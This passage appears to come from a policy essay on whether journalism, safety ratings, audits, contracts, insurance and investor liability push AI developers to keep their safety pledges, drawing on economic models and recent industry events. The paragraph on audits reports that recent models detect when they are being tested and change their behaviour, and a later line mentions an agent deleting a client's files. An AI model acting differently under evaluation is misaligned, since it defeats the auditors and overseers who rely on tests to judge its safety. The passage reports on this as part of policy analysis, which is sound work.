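With b at 0.4 and journalism that is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9), developing safely is worthwhile for a company as long as it costs less than 0.32. If journalists are right only 60% of the time, the limit drops to 0.08. In the full simulations, where some users don't follow good journalism, safe development broke down once it cost more than about 0.25. Disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where readers can't easily tell whether the company or its critics are right, lower q, so safety has to cost less for reputation to sustain it.

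In the model, once most products are safe, users stop paying for good journalism and adopt every product. Unsafe developers then return until paying for journalism becomes worthwhile again. Of more than a million starting points, 38.6% led to a permanent state in which every developer is unsafe and nobody uses AI. These results come from a setting that favours reputation, because an unsafe product harms only the person who chose it. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues say that accounting for harm to society would require a substantially different model.

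*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use its model in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation rather than the developer. The developer still has some reason to make its model safer, because agencies will pay more for a safer one.

But the developer doesn't keep the whole benefit of its safety work, because that work helps every agency and the developer has to bargain with each of them over the fee. Suppose it has equal bargaining power and charges by subscription, and that the transfer parameter, which measures how well its safety data carries over to the agencies' own tasks, is 0.5. If the agencies also invest in safety, Tsoy's formula implies that the developer collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise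 the industry's total profit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more, but their separate negotiations don't lead them to do so. Competition does, however, lead the agencies to spend more on their own safety work than would maximise the industry's profit. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so these results apply to everyday errors, where market incentives ought to be strongest.

Developers might sometimes benefit from being forced to keep their promises. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that weak rules can reduce safety, but that well-chosen minimum standards can make a product safer and benefit both the developer and the company that adapts its model. Neither company would choose that much safety on its own, because it can't rely on the other to do its part. Tsoy's model doesn't reproduce the backfiring effect, so the finding about weak rules depends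 on the assumptions. The benefit to both companies from well-chosen standards may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

### Ratings and audits

Independent ratings are meant to give outsiders information they lack. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents and also on a survey that five companies completed. Procurement officers who don't read safety frameworks can still read the grades, so ratings could make breaches easier to notice and compare.

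There is little sign that buyers use the grades. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, but by the autumn it was the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and pointed out that more than half of them now take part. Tegmark wants the index to succeed, and his claim is about developers, so it doesn't show that any customer or investor changed a decision.

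Companies can also dispute what the grades measure. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, a French developer that received a failing grade, said the method penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safety controls. The grades rest largely on published policies, so a developer may improve its score by writing better documents without changing what it does.

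Outside audits can reveal more, because the auditor sees evidence that the developer hasn't published. An auditor could have counted the chips that OpenAI gave its superalignment team. Audits raise d in the deterrence condition, but the table above shows that even if every breach came to light, the developer would not lose enough from customers leaving to be deterred. Audits are a stronger deterrent if a large client or a regulator requires a good result before the developer can sell. In Tsoy's model, requiring a minimum level of safety never reduces total investment in safety, though a very strict standard can drive the developer out of the market. The model assumes that auditors enforce the standard perfectly.

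In practice, auditors need the developer's permission, and they need its staff to talk to them. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and published facts that customers could not have found themselves. But OpenAI later fired the employee who had been its main technical contact for the investigation, in a dispute over how he had communicated with METR. Business customers had not visibly reacted to METR's findings.

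Recent models can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, which Rost considers a more basic problem than company secrecy. An auditor can make a company disclose what it is keeping secret, but he argues that full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve the testing problem. An auditor could confirm that a developer had run every test it promised and still not know whether the model was safe.

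### Contracts and insurance

A contract clause can let a customer enforce a public promise. A bank could require its supplier to follow the safety framework in force at signing, with a right to end the contract or claim compensation if the supplier weakened it. This would address the problem of revised wording, because Anthropic can't change a signed contract alone the way it can change its own policy. Han and colleagues also suggest that developers could use legal contracts to enforce safety agreements with one another.

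Buyers ask for contractual protection when they see a risk to themselves. After the Pentagon dispute, two financial firms would sign with Anthropic only if they could cancel at any time. They were worried about the government's action against Anthropic, not its safety pledges, but the case shows that buyers can make a supplier accept worse terms because of uncertainty, before anything goes wrong.

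A safety clause is weak because only the parties to the contract can enforce it. If a developer skips a test for bioweapons knowledge, a customer such as a bank has probably lost nothing and may prefer a discount to a lawsuit. The clause would protect the public only if a customer insisted on it, and a customer that does so alone has to do the negotiating while everyone shares the benefit. Governments could do this more easily than banks because they are large customers and are responsible for the public, but the Pentagon used its position as a customer to demand fewer restrictions.

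Insurance could also put a price on risk to outsiders. An insurer that expects to pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge less if they are good. The developer would then save money every year by being careful, even if nobody exposed a breach.

The insurance cover available at present is probably too small for this. According to Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by CBS News, no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a policy covers $10 billion and the yearly chance of a claim for the full amount is 0.1%, the expected cost is $10 million a year. Safeguards that halve that chance would save the developer about $5 million a year, far less than the $0.4 billion it might lose through a month's delay. The policy would have to cover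 about $800 billion for the yearly saving to match that loss.

Insurers have no history of AI catastrophes to help them estimate the chance of one. They may charge every developer a similar price or refuse to cover the worst cases, and either way a careful developer saves little. A company with good cover might even take more risks, because its insurer would pay for the damage. Insurance is therefore more likely to affect everyday failures, such as an agent deleting a client's files, which already give customers a reason to leave.

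### Liability to investors

A developer that sells shares to the public faces legal consequences for misleading investors. The State of AI argues that this changes the meaning of Anthropic's warnings about existential risk. For years those warnings helped the company stand out and had few downsides for it, but a prospectus is a formal statement to people deciding whether to buy its shares.

The threat of a lawsuit or fine can affect what companies disclose. Facebook's settlement with the SEC, for example, gives lawyers a reason to correct statements that are no longer true. But liability may not make companies behave more safely, because they can protect themselves by promising less. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic tells investors that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate.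 A shareholder would struggle to show that such a statement was false.

Investors may not want more caution. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot, analysts could criticise Anthropic for being slow and too safe. An investor who bought shares for their growth could lose more when a company keeps a safety pledge than when it breaks one.

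Shareholder lawsuits have the same limitation as the market. To recover money, shareholders generally have to show that the deception caused them a loss, usually because the share price fell when the truth came out. If investors don't care that a developer skipped a test meant to protect strangers, the price won't fall and they will have no loss to claim. A regulator such as the SEC can still impose a penalty, as it did on Facebook, but its job is to protect investors, and most of the people safety pledges are meant to protect aren't investors.
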